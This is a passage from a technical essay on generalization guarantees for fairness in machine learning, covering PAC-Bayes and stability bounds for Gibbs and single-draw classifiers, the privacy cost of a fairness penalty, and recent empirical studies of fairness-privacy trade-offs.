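|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.024 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1 | 4.2 | 0.027 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0 | 8.1 | 0.031 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 1 | 88 | 0.070 | 0.35 |

At γ = 10 and λ = 1, a Gibbs classifier with a training gap of 0.10 has a population gap between 0 and 0.23. At γ = 100, the population gap could be as large as 0.35 even if the training gap is zero.

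Penalizing unfairness loosens the fairness guarantee. At γ = 100, raising λ from 0 to 1 more than doubles the margin. The penalty uses the group error rates, which are the noisiest measurements in the data, so the posterior can move further from the prior. The penalty may still be worth having because it lowers the training gap, to which the developer adds the margin.

Some of the width can be avoided by solving the inequality in step 3 numerically, before the simplifications that lead to the closed formula. In the last row, this gives a KL divergence of at most 44 and a margin of 0.26. The failure probability is also smaller than 4%, because the basic bound holds for all posteriors at once, including $Q=P$, so only three events can go wrong, with a total probability of 1.5%. A hundred times as many records, in the same proportions, would reduce the margin in the last row far more, to 0.014.

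With 10,000 records, however, a developer who wants a tight guarantee has to use a small γ, and the posterior then depends little on the data. At γ = 10, a useless classifier with a loss of 0.50 has 8% of the weight of a good one with a loss of 0.25. If there are more than about a dozen useless classifiers for every good one, the useless ones together have most of the weight.

### Tests on real data

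The 2019 paper has no experiments and leaves real applications to future work. Bastian and colleagues provided a test in February 2026, using four datasets: Adult (US census records, for predicting income), COMPAS (criminal records, for predicting reoffending), German credit, and MEPS (a US survey of medical expenditure). For each dataset they considered two sensitive attributes, held back 20% of the records for testing, and averaged the results over five random seeds. Their classifiers were weighted combinations of rules that each compare one feature with a threshold.

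They used Oneto's work in two ways. One method took the 2019 bound as its training objective, so that it searched directly for the posterior with the best guarantee. The other used the posterior from the 2020 paper and calculated the guarantee afterwards. Bastian and colleagues compared these with two methods of their own, which minimize new bounds for a Gibbs classifier and for a deterministic majority vote. On Adult with gender as the sensitive attribute, and demographic parity as the measure of fairness, they reported:

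| Method | Test error | Demographic parity gap on test data | Guaranteed limit on that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic vote, new bound | 20.3% | 3.75% | 5.3% |
| Gibbs classifier, new bound | 42.6% | 0.93% | 4.6% |
| Gibbs classifier, 2019 bound | 42.6% | 0.93% | 4.5% |
| Gibbs classifier, 2020 posterior | 49.6% | 0.01% | 3.5% |

The 2020 posterior looks almost perfectly fair, but it also predicts almost at random. Only 24% of the people in Adult earn more than $50,000, so a rule that predicts a low income for everybody has an error of 24% and a demographic parity gap of zero. Both values are lower than those of all three Gibbs classifiers in the table.

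Most of this is probably due to how Bastian and colleagues selected the settings. Of all the versions of a method they trained, they reported the one with the best fairness guarantee, whatever its error. This favors near-random classifiers, because a posterior close to a uniform prior has almost no KL divergence and a coin toss treats both groups alike. For all eight combinations of dataset and attribute, the selected version of the 2020 posterior had an error between 49.2% and 49.8%. With equal opportunity, for which Oneto and colleagues designed it, the error was 28.1% on Adult with race and at least 46% everywhere else. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the posterior could achieve at reasonable accuracy.

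There is also a discrepancy between the text and the table of results in the February 2026 version. According to the text, the new bound for Gibbs classifiers is tighter than the 2019 bound on Adult, on German credit and on MEPS with gender, and about as tight elsewhere. The table shows the reverse. On German credit with gender, for example, it gives a limit of 27.8% for the new bound and 9.9% for the 2019 bound. The 2019 bound cannot be that low. The training set had 800 records, about 250 of them in the smaller group, and with groups that small the margin alone is over 14 percentage points, even with a KL divergence of zero and δ = 1. The labels of the two rows are probably swapped, in which case the text is right, which is consistent with the tighter inequality behind the new bound. The new bound changed only the guarantee, since the two objectives gave the same test results throughout.

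### Two unfair classifiers with a gap of zero

Bastian and colleagues also object to what the 2019 bound measures. Their example is an extreme version of classifiers A and B from the first section. A is wrong about everyone in group 1 and right about everyone in group 2, while B is the reverse. Each has a gap of 1, the largest possible, but an even mixture of them has a gap of zero. The theorem can therefore certify a Gibbs classifier as nearly fair even though every classifier in it is as unfair as possible.

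The zero is correct for fairness in expectation over the draws, since qualified applicants in both groups face the same 50% chance of rejection. It no longer applies once the developer settles on A or B, whether by a single draw or by choice.

The fair posterior gives some protection here, because it penalizes the gap of each classifier separately. At γ = 10 and λ = 1, A and B each have about 1/22,000 of the weight of a perfectly fair classifier with the same error. That is no help if the set contains no fairer classifier. But the repair to the proof also yields a guarantee that A and B cannot fool. Under the same conditions as the original theorem,

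$$\mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}\,\Delta(f)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}\,\hat\Delta(f)+\text{the same margin} .$$

The developer averages the gaps of the individual classifiers instead of calculating the gap of the average. For A and B that average is 1, so the problem is obvious. By Markov's inequality, fewer than half of draws have a gap of more than twice the right-hand side. In the running example at γ = 10, an average training gap of 0.10 gives a right-hand side of 0.23, so a single draw has a gap below 0.46 with probability at least one half. This guarantee is weak, and it covers only a random draw, not a particular classifier that someone has picked out.

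The bound also does not cover the majority vote, which gives each person the answer that most of the posterior's weight supports. For ordinary error, the vote's risk is at most twice that of the Gibbs classifier, because at least half the weight is wrong whenever the vote is wrong. No similar limit holds for the difference between groups. Suppose that 40% of the weight is wrong about every person in group 1, while in group 2, 60% is wrong about two thirds of the people and none is wrong about the rest. The Gibbs classifier then has an error rate of 40% in both groups, but the vote is right about everyone in group 1 and wrong about two thirds of group 2.

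### Guarantees for one classifier

In many uses a fixed classifier is the only acceptable kind. Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes*, give the example of breast cancer diagnosis, where a patient needs one consistent answer. They get from the Gibbs classifier to a fixed classifier $h$ with an exact identity. Let $u$ be the average share of the posterior that is wrong about the people $h$ gets wrong, and $v$ the share that is wrong about the people $h$ gets right. Then

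$$R(G_Q)=u\,R(h)+v\,[1-R(h)],\qquad\text{so}\qquad R(h)=\frac{R(G_Q)-v}{u-v} .$$

For a majority vote, $u$ is at least one half and $v$ is at least zero, which gives the factor of two again. The weights often allow a better bound. With three voters of weight 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, no group has a combined weight strictly between 0.40 and 0.60, so whenever the vote is wrong, voters with at least 60% of the weight are wrong.

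Bastian and colleagues extended this to fairness. Limiting the gap in risk between two groups requires an upper limit on one group's risk and a lower limit on the other's, so they added upper limits on $u$ and $v$ and applied the identity to each group. How well this works depends on the weights. Suppose the Gibbs classifier has a risk of 0.30 in both groups. With the three voters above, the vote's risk in each group could be anywhere from 0 to 0.50, so the gap could be as large as 0.50. If one voter has 95% of the weight, the range is 0.26 to 0.32, and the gap is at most about 0.05. The method therefore adjusts the weights after training to make them more lopsided, which brings the vote closer to a single simple rule. It gave useful limits on Adult, but on MEPS with gender, the dataset with the most features, it guaranteed only that the gap was at most 40%, when the measured gap was 4.5%.

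A randomized algorithm needs a guarantee between those for a Gibbs classifier and those for a fixed one. *Disintegrated* PAC-Bayes bounds hold with high probability for one classifier drawn from the posterior. Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, derive such bounds for measures that focus on the subgroups with the highest risk. These measures differ from the gap, but a low upper bound on every group's error rate also limits the difference between any two groups.

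### Other routes to a fairness bound

Woodworth and colleagues (2017) and Agarwal and colleagues (2018) proved fairness guarantees for particular learning algorithms without using PAC-Bayes theory. *Fairness Trade-Offs and Partial Debiasing* studies the whole trade-off between loss and fairness penalties. It gives upper limits that use only the sample, and a formula for the large-sample distribution of the difference between the measured and the true trade-off.

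Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, first checked whether the problem occurs in practice by training neural networks on COMPAS with ordinary training and with three methods that penalize unfairness. The networks from all four were less fair on new people than on the training data, especially when there were few records. Some of the fairness methods narrowed this generalization gap slightly, but others widened it, in some cases to twice the gap under ordinary training.

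Their bounds replace the KL divergence with mutual information, a measure of how much the trained model reveals about its training records. In the simplest version for demographic parity, with $m_1$ and $m_2$ people in the two groups, the limit is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{m_1+2}+\frac{1}{m_2+2} .$$

For 10,000 records and the same mutual information, the bound is 2.8 times as large with a split of 9,000 to 1,000 as with an even split. Laakom and colleagues believe theirs is the first bound to link fairness generalization explicitly to group imbalance, but the size of the smaller group already determines the rate in the 2019 theorem. The new bounds apply only to an average over training sets, unlike the PAC-Bayes bound.

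They drew a simple remedy from the formula, which was to fill half of every training batch from each group. On COMPAS, with groups defined by gender and 2,500 records, this cut the demographic parity gap on test data from 0.026 to 0.003 for one method and from 0.098 to 0.008 for another, but only from 0.136 to 0.126 for a third. These figures do not separate better generalization from a fairer fit to the training data, so they support the remedy more than the theory behind it.

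Laakom and colleagues dismiss the bound in the 2020 paper as impossible to compute in realistic settings, such as deep neural networks. They are right about an arbitrary posterior, because its divergence from an unknown prior can't be calculated. For the fair posterior, however, the limit on the KL divergence takes a few lines of arithmetic, however large the network is. The other half of the guarantee, the training gap of the Gibbs classifier, is harder to compute because measuring it requires samples from the posterior.

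## One sampling rule for fairness, privacy and generalization

Oneto and colleagues introduced the fair posterior to keep a KL divergence small, but a single draw from it also protects privacy, for the same reason that a draw from Catoni's posterior does. In a 2018 talk, *Enhancing Multitask Learning with Fairness and Privacy Constraints*, Pontil had named the links between privacy and fairness as future work. Oneto and colleagues took up those links in their 2020 paper, moving from PAC-Bayes theory to stability and then to differential privacy.

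The PAC-Bayes part keeps the 2019 bounds for the Gibbs classifier, which rely on a prior. Stability theory gives a bound without one, because changing one training record barely changes the posterior and therefore barely changes the Gibbs classifier's average loss on any person. But this bound still covers only an average over classifiers. The third step is to draw one classifier and keep it, which protects the privacy of the people in the data and gives a guarantee for the classifier the developer will use.

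The third step matters most for fairness. One can apply the Hoeffding-type bound for private algorithms separately to each group's positive cases. In the running example with λ = 1, the drawn classifier's population gap is then, with 95% confidence, within 0.12 of its training gap at γ = 10 and within 0.31 at γ = 100. These margins are only slightly smaller than the 0.13 and 0.35 that the 2019 formula gave for the Gibbs classifier. But two classifiers that are unfair in opposite directions can no longer cancel out, because the developer measures the gap of the one classifier drawn.

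### The privacy cost of the fairness term

For a draw that considers only the error, ε = 2γ/n. The fairness term raises this, because one record counts for more in a small group than in the whole dataset. Suppose someone replaces one of the 10,000 records:

1. The training error changes by at most 1/10,000.
2. In the worst case, a positive case leaves group 2 and a positive case joins group 1. The first group's error rate then changes by about 1/3,000 at most and the second's by 1/1,000, so the gap between them changes by at most 0.0013.
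3. With λ = 1, the cost changes by at most about 0.0014, and ε is 2γ times that.

In general,

$$\varepsilon=2\gamma\left[\frac1n+\lambda\left(\frac1{n_1}+\frac1{n_2}\right)\right].$$

At γ = 100, ε rises from 0.02 to about 0.29. To bring ε back to 0.02, the developer would have to lower γ to about 7. With 1,000 classifiers to choose from, the drawn classifier's cost could then exceed the lowest cost by as much as 1.4, on a scale from 0 to 2.

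The protection is also uneven. The relevant value is still 0.02 when one applicant with a negative label replaces another, but it is 0.09 when one positive case replaces another in group 1, and 0.22 in group 2. The qualified members of the smaller group, whom the fairness term is often meant to help, therefore get the weakest privacy.

Even the figure of 0.29 depends on the group sizes staying near 3,000 and 1,000. Differential privacy must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including those in which group 2 has a single positive case. Suppose two classifiers are perfect on everyone else, but only one is right about this person. If replacing the person's record reverses which one is right, the classifiers' gaps of 0 and 1 swap. At γ = 100, the probability of drawing either one then changes by a factor of about $e^{100}$, however many records there are, so an ε of order 1/n cannot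 cover this case.

A developer can repair the privacy guarantee by choosing minimum group sizes before seeing the data, say 3,000 and 1,000, and dividing a group's errors by its minimum whenever the group is smaller. Then ε is at most 0.29 for every dataset, but the penalty understates the error rate of any group below its minimum. The generalization margins of 0.12 and 0.31 do not need this change, because one can treat the group sizes as given when deriving them.

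### The argument of 2023

Oneto and colleagues extended the cost from two terms to five in the 2023 paper. The argument has five premises:

1. A developer can express each desired property as a number to minimize. Besides error and unfairness, these are errors on people whom the previous version of the model handled well; fragility, which is the worst loss that a small change to a person's features can cause, averaged over people; and the difficulty of approximating the classifier near each person with a simple, explainable model. The developer meets some other requirements, such as low computing cost, by restricting the set of classifiers.
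2. These numbers can go into one weighted sum, with a weight λ for each.
3. The Boltzmann distribution turns the sum into a rule for drawing classifiers.
4. One record changes each term by at most a constant divided by n, so it barely changes the distribution as long as γ times the sum of the weights is small compared with n.
5. Stability theory and differential privacy convert this small influence into a limit on the generalization gap of every term.

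The approach is attractive because it can cover a new property by adding a term, without a new theory. It depends most on the fourth premise, which the fairness term fits poorly. Oneto and colleagues call their constants universal, but in the running example the constant for unfairness would have to be about 27, compared with 2 for error, and the unfairness constant grows without limit as the smaller group shrinks.

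### Testing the two theorems

Write $M$ for the population value of any of the five terms, $\hat M$ for its training value and Λ for the sum of the weights. The first theorem concerns the Gibbs classifier. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|M-\hat M|\le c_1\frac{\gamma\Lambda}{n}+c_2\,\gamma(\Lambda+1)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(c_3/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The second concerns a single draw. It is differentially private, with ε equal to γ/n times a weighted sum of the λs. If γ is at most a constant times $\sqrt n/\Lambda$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

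$$|M-\hat M|\le \sqrt{\frac{c_4\ln(c_5/\delta)}{n}} .$$

Oneto and colleagues omit both proofs for lack of space and conclude that γ may grow as fast as $\sqrt n$ in both cases. This follows for the single draw, where the bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, but not for the Gibbs classifier. If γ = $\sqrt n$, the two factors of $\sqrt n$ in the second term of the Gibbs bound cancel, and the bound stays the same size however much data there is.

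The printed theorem also fails at the other extreme, γ = 0. The right-hand side is then zero, but even a classifier chosen without data has a training error that differs from its risk by chance. The 1 in (Λ + 1) presumably stands for this ordinary sampling error, in which case γ should not multiply it. Correcting this would not solve the problem at $\sqrt n$.

The likely source of the problem is the stability bound that Elisseeff and colleagues gave in 2005, which the 2023 paper cites. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a deterministic rule (the Gibbs classifier counts as one, if one uses its average loss), it limits the gap to

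$$2\beta+(1+4n\beta)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

Since β is of order γ/n, the product of $n\beta$ and $1/\sqrt n$ is of order $\gamma/\sqrt n$.

Later work removes the obstacle. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, point out that the old argument adds up the fluctuations of the n individual losses as if they could all move together, when in a stable algorithm they are nearly uncorrelated. Building on work by Feldman and Vondrák, they reduced the stability term from order $\beta\sqrt n$ to order $\beta\ln n$. In August 2026 Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, removed the remaining $\ln n$. With γ = $\sqrt n$, no fairness term and 95% confidence, the limits are:

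| Records | γ | Gibbs classifier, 2005 bound | Gibbs classifier, 2026 bound | One private draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | about 10 | 5.5 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | about 10 | 0.54 | 0.0020 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | about 10 | 0.054 | 0.0002 |

The 2026 bound shrinks as it should, but its constants are so large that at 10,000 records it is still above 1, which makes it useless. Better constants could help, but stability alone can't guarantee a better rate. Dewasurendra (2026) proved this in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* by constructing a stable learner whose generalization gap matches the 2026 bound up to a constant factor, at every confidence level from ordinary to extreme. The learner is artificial and has exponentially many features.

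However, the Boltzmann distribution has more structure than stability captures. The 2019 PAC-Bayes bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, up to a logarithmic factor, when γ grows like $\sqrt n$, because the limit on the KL divergence then barely grows. So Oneto and colleagues were right about error and fairness for the Gibbs classifier, but their earlier method gives a better proof than the theorem they presented.

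### Close values are not always good values

Both theorems limit the difference between training and population values, but they don't guarantee that any of those values will be low. At γ = 0, the rule satisfies both theorems (the first in corrected form) with ε = 0, but it learns nothing from the training data.

If the set of classifiers is finite, the exponential weights supply part of what is missing. With N classifiers, there is a 95% probability that the weighted sum of the drawn classifier is within $\ln(20N)/\gamma$ of the lowest available. This margin also shrinks when γ grows like $\sqrt n$, so with enough data the rule finds a classifier whose weighted sum is close to the best.

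A sum can be low even when one of its terms is high. Suppose that each group in the running example has 5,000 applicants, so 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 would repay. A classifier that makes no mistakes has a demographic parity gap of 0.40, while one that accepts both groups at the same rate must be wrong about at least 20% of applicants. With equal weights on error and unfairness, the second can have the lower sum, 0.20 against 0.40. If unfairness gets only a quarter of the weight of error, the first has the lower sum, 0.10 against 0.20. The theorems apply equally to either choice, and no choice of γ or of the weights produces a classifier with both low error and low unfairness. Oneto and colleagues acknowledge that the terms are in tension. They prove that the compromise a developer sees on the training data will carry over to the population.

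### Drawing from the distribution

To draw from the Boltzmann distribution, an algorithm needs each classifier's share of the total weight. With 1,000 classifiers, the total is a sum of 1,000 numbers. For a model with a million adjustable parameters, it is an integral over a million dimensions, and the function being integrated jumps whenever a small change in the parameters changes the classifier's decision about someone. The 2023 paper includes this integral in its definition but gives no way to compute it.

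One exact method avoids computing the total. The algorithm picks a classifier uniformly at random, keeps it with probability $e^{-\gamma\cdot\text{cost}}$, and otherwise starts again. If one classifier in a thousand has a cost of 0.25 and all others have 0.50, this takes about 150 attempts on average at γ = 10 and about 70 trillion at γ = 100.

Practical methods instead take a random walk through the classifiers, moving more readily towards those with higher weight. Each step uses only the ratio of two weights, so the total cancels. But the walk reaches the right distribution only in the limit, and the developer has to stop it earlier. Suppose that the probability of any set of outputs is then off by at most τ. Writing $\tilde A$ for the approximate sampler and applying the definition of differential privacy between two such errors gives

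$$\Pr[\tilde A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\tilde A(D')\in S]+(1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\tau .$$

This is approximate differential privacy, and the added probability needs to be tiny. With τ = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, the added probability is about 2%. An algorithm that publishes the whole dataset 2% of the time, and ignores the data otherwise, would meet the same standard. A common rule of thumb is that the added probability should be far below 1/n, where n is the number of records, so with 10,000 records τ would have to be far below 0.00005. A bound that small is hard to verify for a random walk over neural networks.

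Generalization is much less sensitive to sampling error than privacy is. An error of τ in the sampling raises the failure probability of a bound from δ to at most δ + τ. A sampler could therefore be good enough for the accuracy and fairness guarantees but not for the privacy guarantee, and a developer could not detect this from the classifier's measured performance.

### Do privacy and fairness conflict?

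Other researchers have found that privacy and fairness can be incompatible. *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (Mangold, Perrot and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2019 result by Cummings and colleagues that, in some settings, requiring both leaves only classifiers of trivial accuracy. When the fairness requirement is exact, this happens because an ε-private algorithm that can return a classifier on one dataset can return it on every dataset of the same size. Changing all n records lowers the probability of returning that classifier by a factor of at most $e^{n\varepsilon}$, so the probability never reaches zero. An algorithm that must always return a classifier with a training gap of exactly zero can therefore use only classifiers whose gap is zero on every possible dataset, which are the ones that accept everybody or reject everybody.

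This result does not apply to Oneto's rule because the rule penalizes unfairness without forbidding it. Every classifier, even a very unfair one, keeps some probability of being sampled. In *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, Watson (2026) similarly treats the conflict as a trade-off among privacy, accuracy and fairness.

Several groups have built learners that make such a trade-off without sampling from a Boltzmann distribution. Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2018) proposed two in *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, both for equalized odds, which requires equal error rates across groups on both positive and negative cases. The simpler one privately adjusts the decisions of an existing classifier, but as Jagielski and colleagues admit, it needs each applicant's group to make a decision, which can itself count as unequal treatment. Lowy, Gupta and Razaviyayn (2022) developed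 a method in *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning* that provably converges even when trained on small random batches. In *Differentially Private Fair Binary Classifications*, Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2024) start with a separate classifier for each group and privately combine them into one that satisfies demographic parity.

Mangold and colleagues asked how much making a model private can change its fairness. They trained logistic regression models and made them private by adding random noise to the parameters. A small shift in the parameters can flip decisions only for people near the model's decision boundary, so it can change each group's accuracy, and hence the gap between groups, only a little. The shift is of order $\sqrt p/(n\varepsilon)$, where p is the number of parameters. At ε = 1 and 99% confidence, privacy changed their measure of equal opportunity by at most 0.104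 on a dataset of celebrity photographs with 182,339 training records, and by at most 0.0017 on US census data with about 1.5 million. The bounds became meaningful at about 100,000 records, so they would not help in the running example. They also limit only the change in fairness, so if the original model is unfair, the private one may be equally unfair.

Two studies from July 2026 measured how the burden falls on different groups. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) tested how fairness methods affect privacy. They applied five such methods to decision trees, random forests and neural networks, using ten variants of six datasets and a synthetic benchmark, and averaged the results over 20 runs. They then attacked the models, trying to tell for each subgroup whose records had been in the training data. Fairness methods did not consistently make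 the attacks easier; the effect depended on the method, the type of model and the size of the subgroup. Differential privacy reliably made the attacks harder, but its effect on accuracy was very uneven. Some subgroups kept acceptable accuracy, while for others, often the underrepresented ones, accuracy fell almost to chance.

Naidu (2026), in *Privacy Cost as Equity Input*, measured each group's exposure by its generalization gap, which limits how well a simple attack of this kind can do. The gap is the group's accuracy on training data minus its accuracy on test data. Naidu trained models with noise added at every step, on four datasets with 50 random seeds each, and divided each group's rate of positive predictions by its exposure. On Adult, with race as the sensitive attribute, the demographic parity gap was smallest at ε = 5 and 10, while the new ratio was most equal across groups without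 privacy. That may be partly arithmetic, since more overfitting makes both groups' ratios smaller and so brings them closer together. On COMPAS, a positive prediction is a harm, so the ratio's two components are easier to interpret than the ratio itself. African-American defendants had both greater exposure and more predictions of reoffending.

At ε = 0.1, the strongest privacy setting Naidu tried, the generalization gaps of both groups nearly disappeared, as the theory predicts. Naidu attributes this to noise so strong that it pushes the models towards random predictions. Oneto's single draw at γ = 100 has an ε of 0.02 without the fairness term and 0.29 with it, so its guarantees are in roughly the same range. The training methods differ and the ε values are not strictly comparable, but Naidu's experiment shows that a model can have almost no generalization gap because it has learned very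 little.
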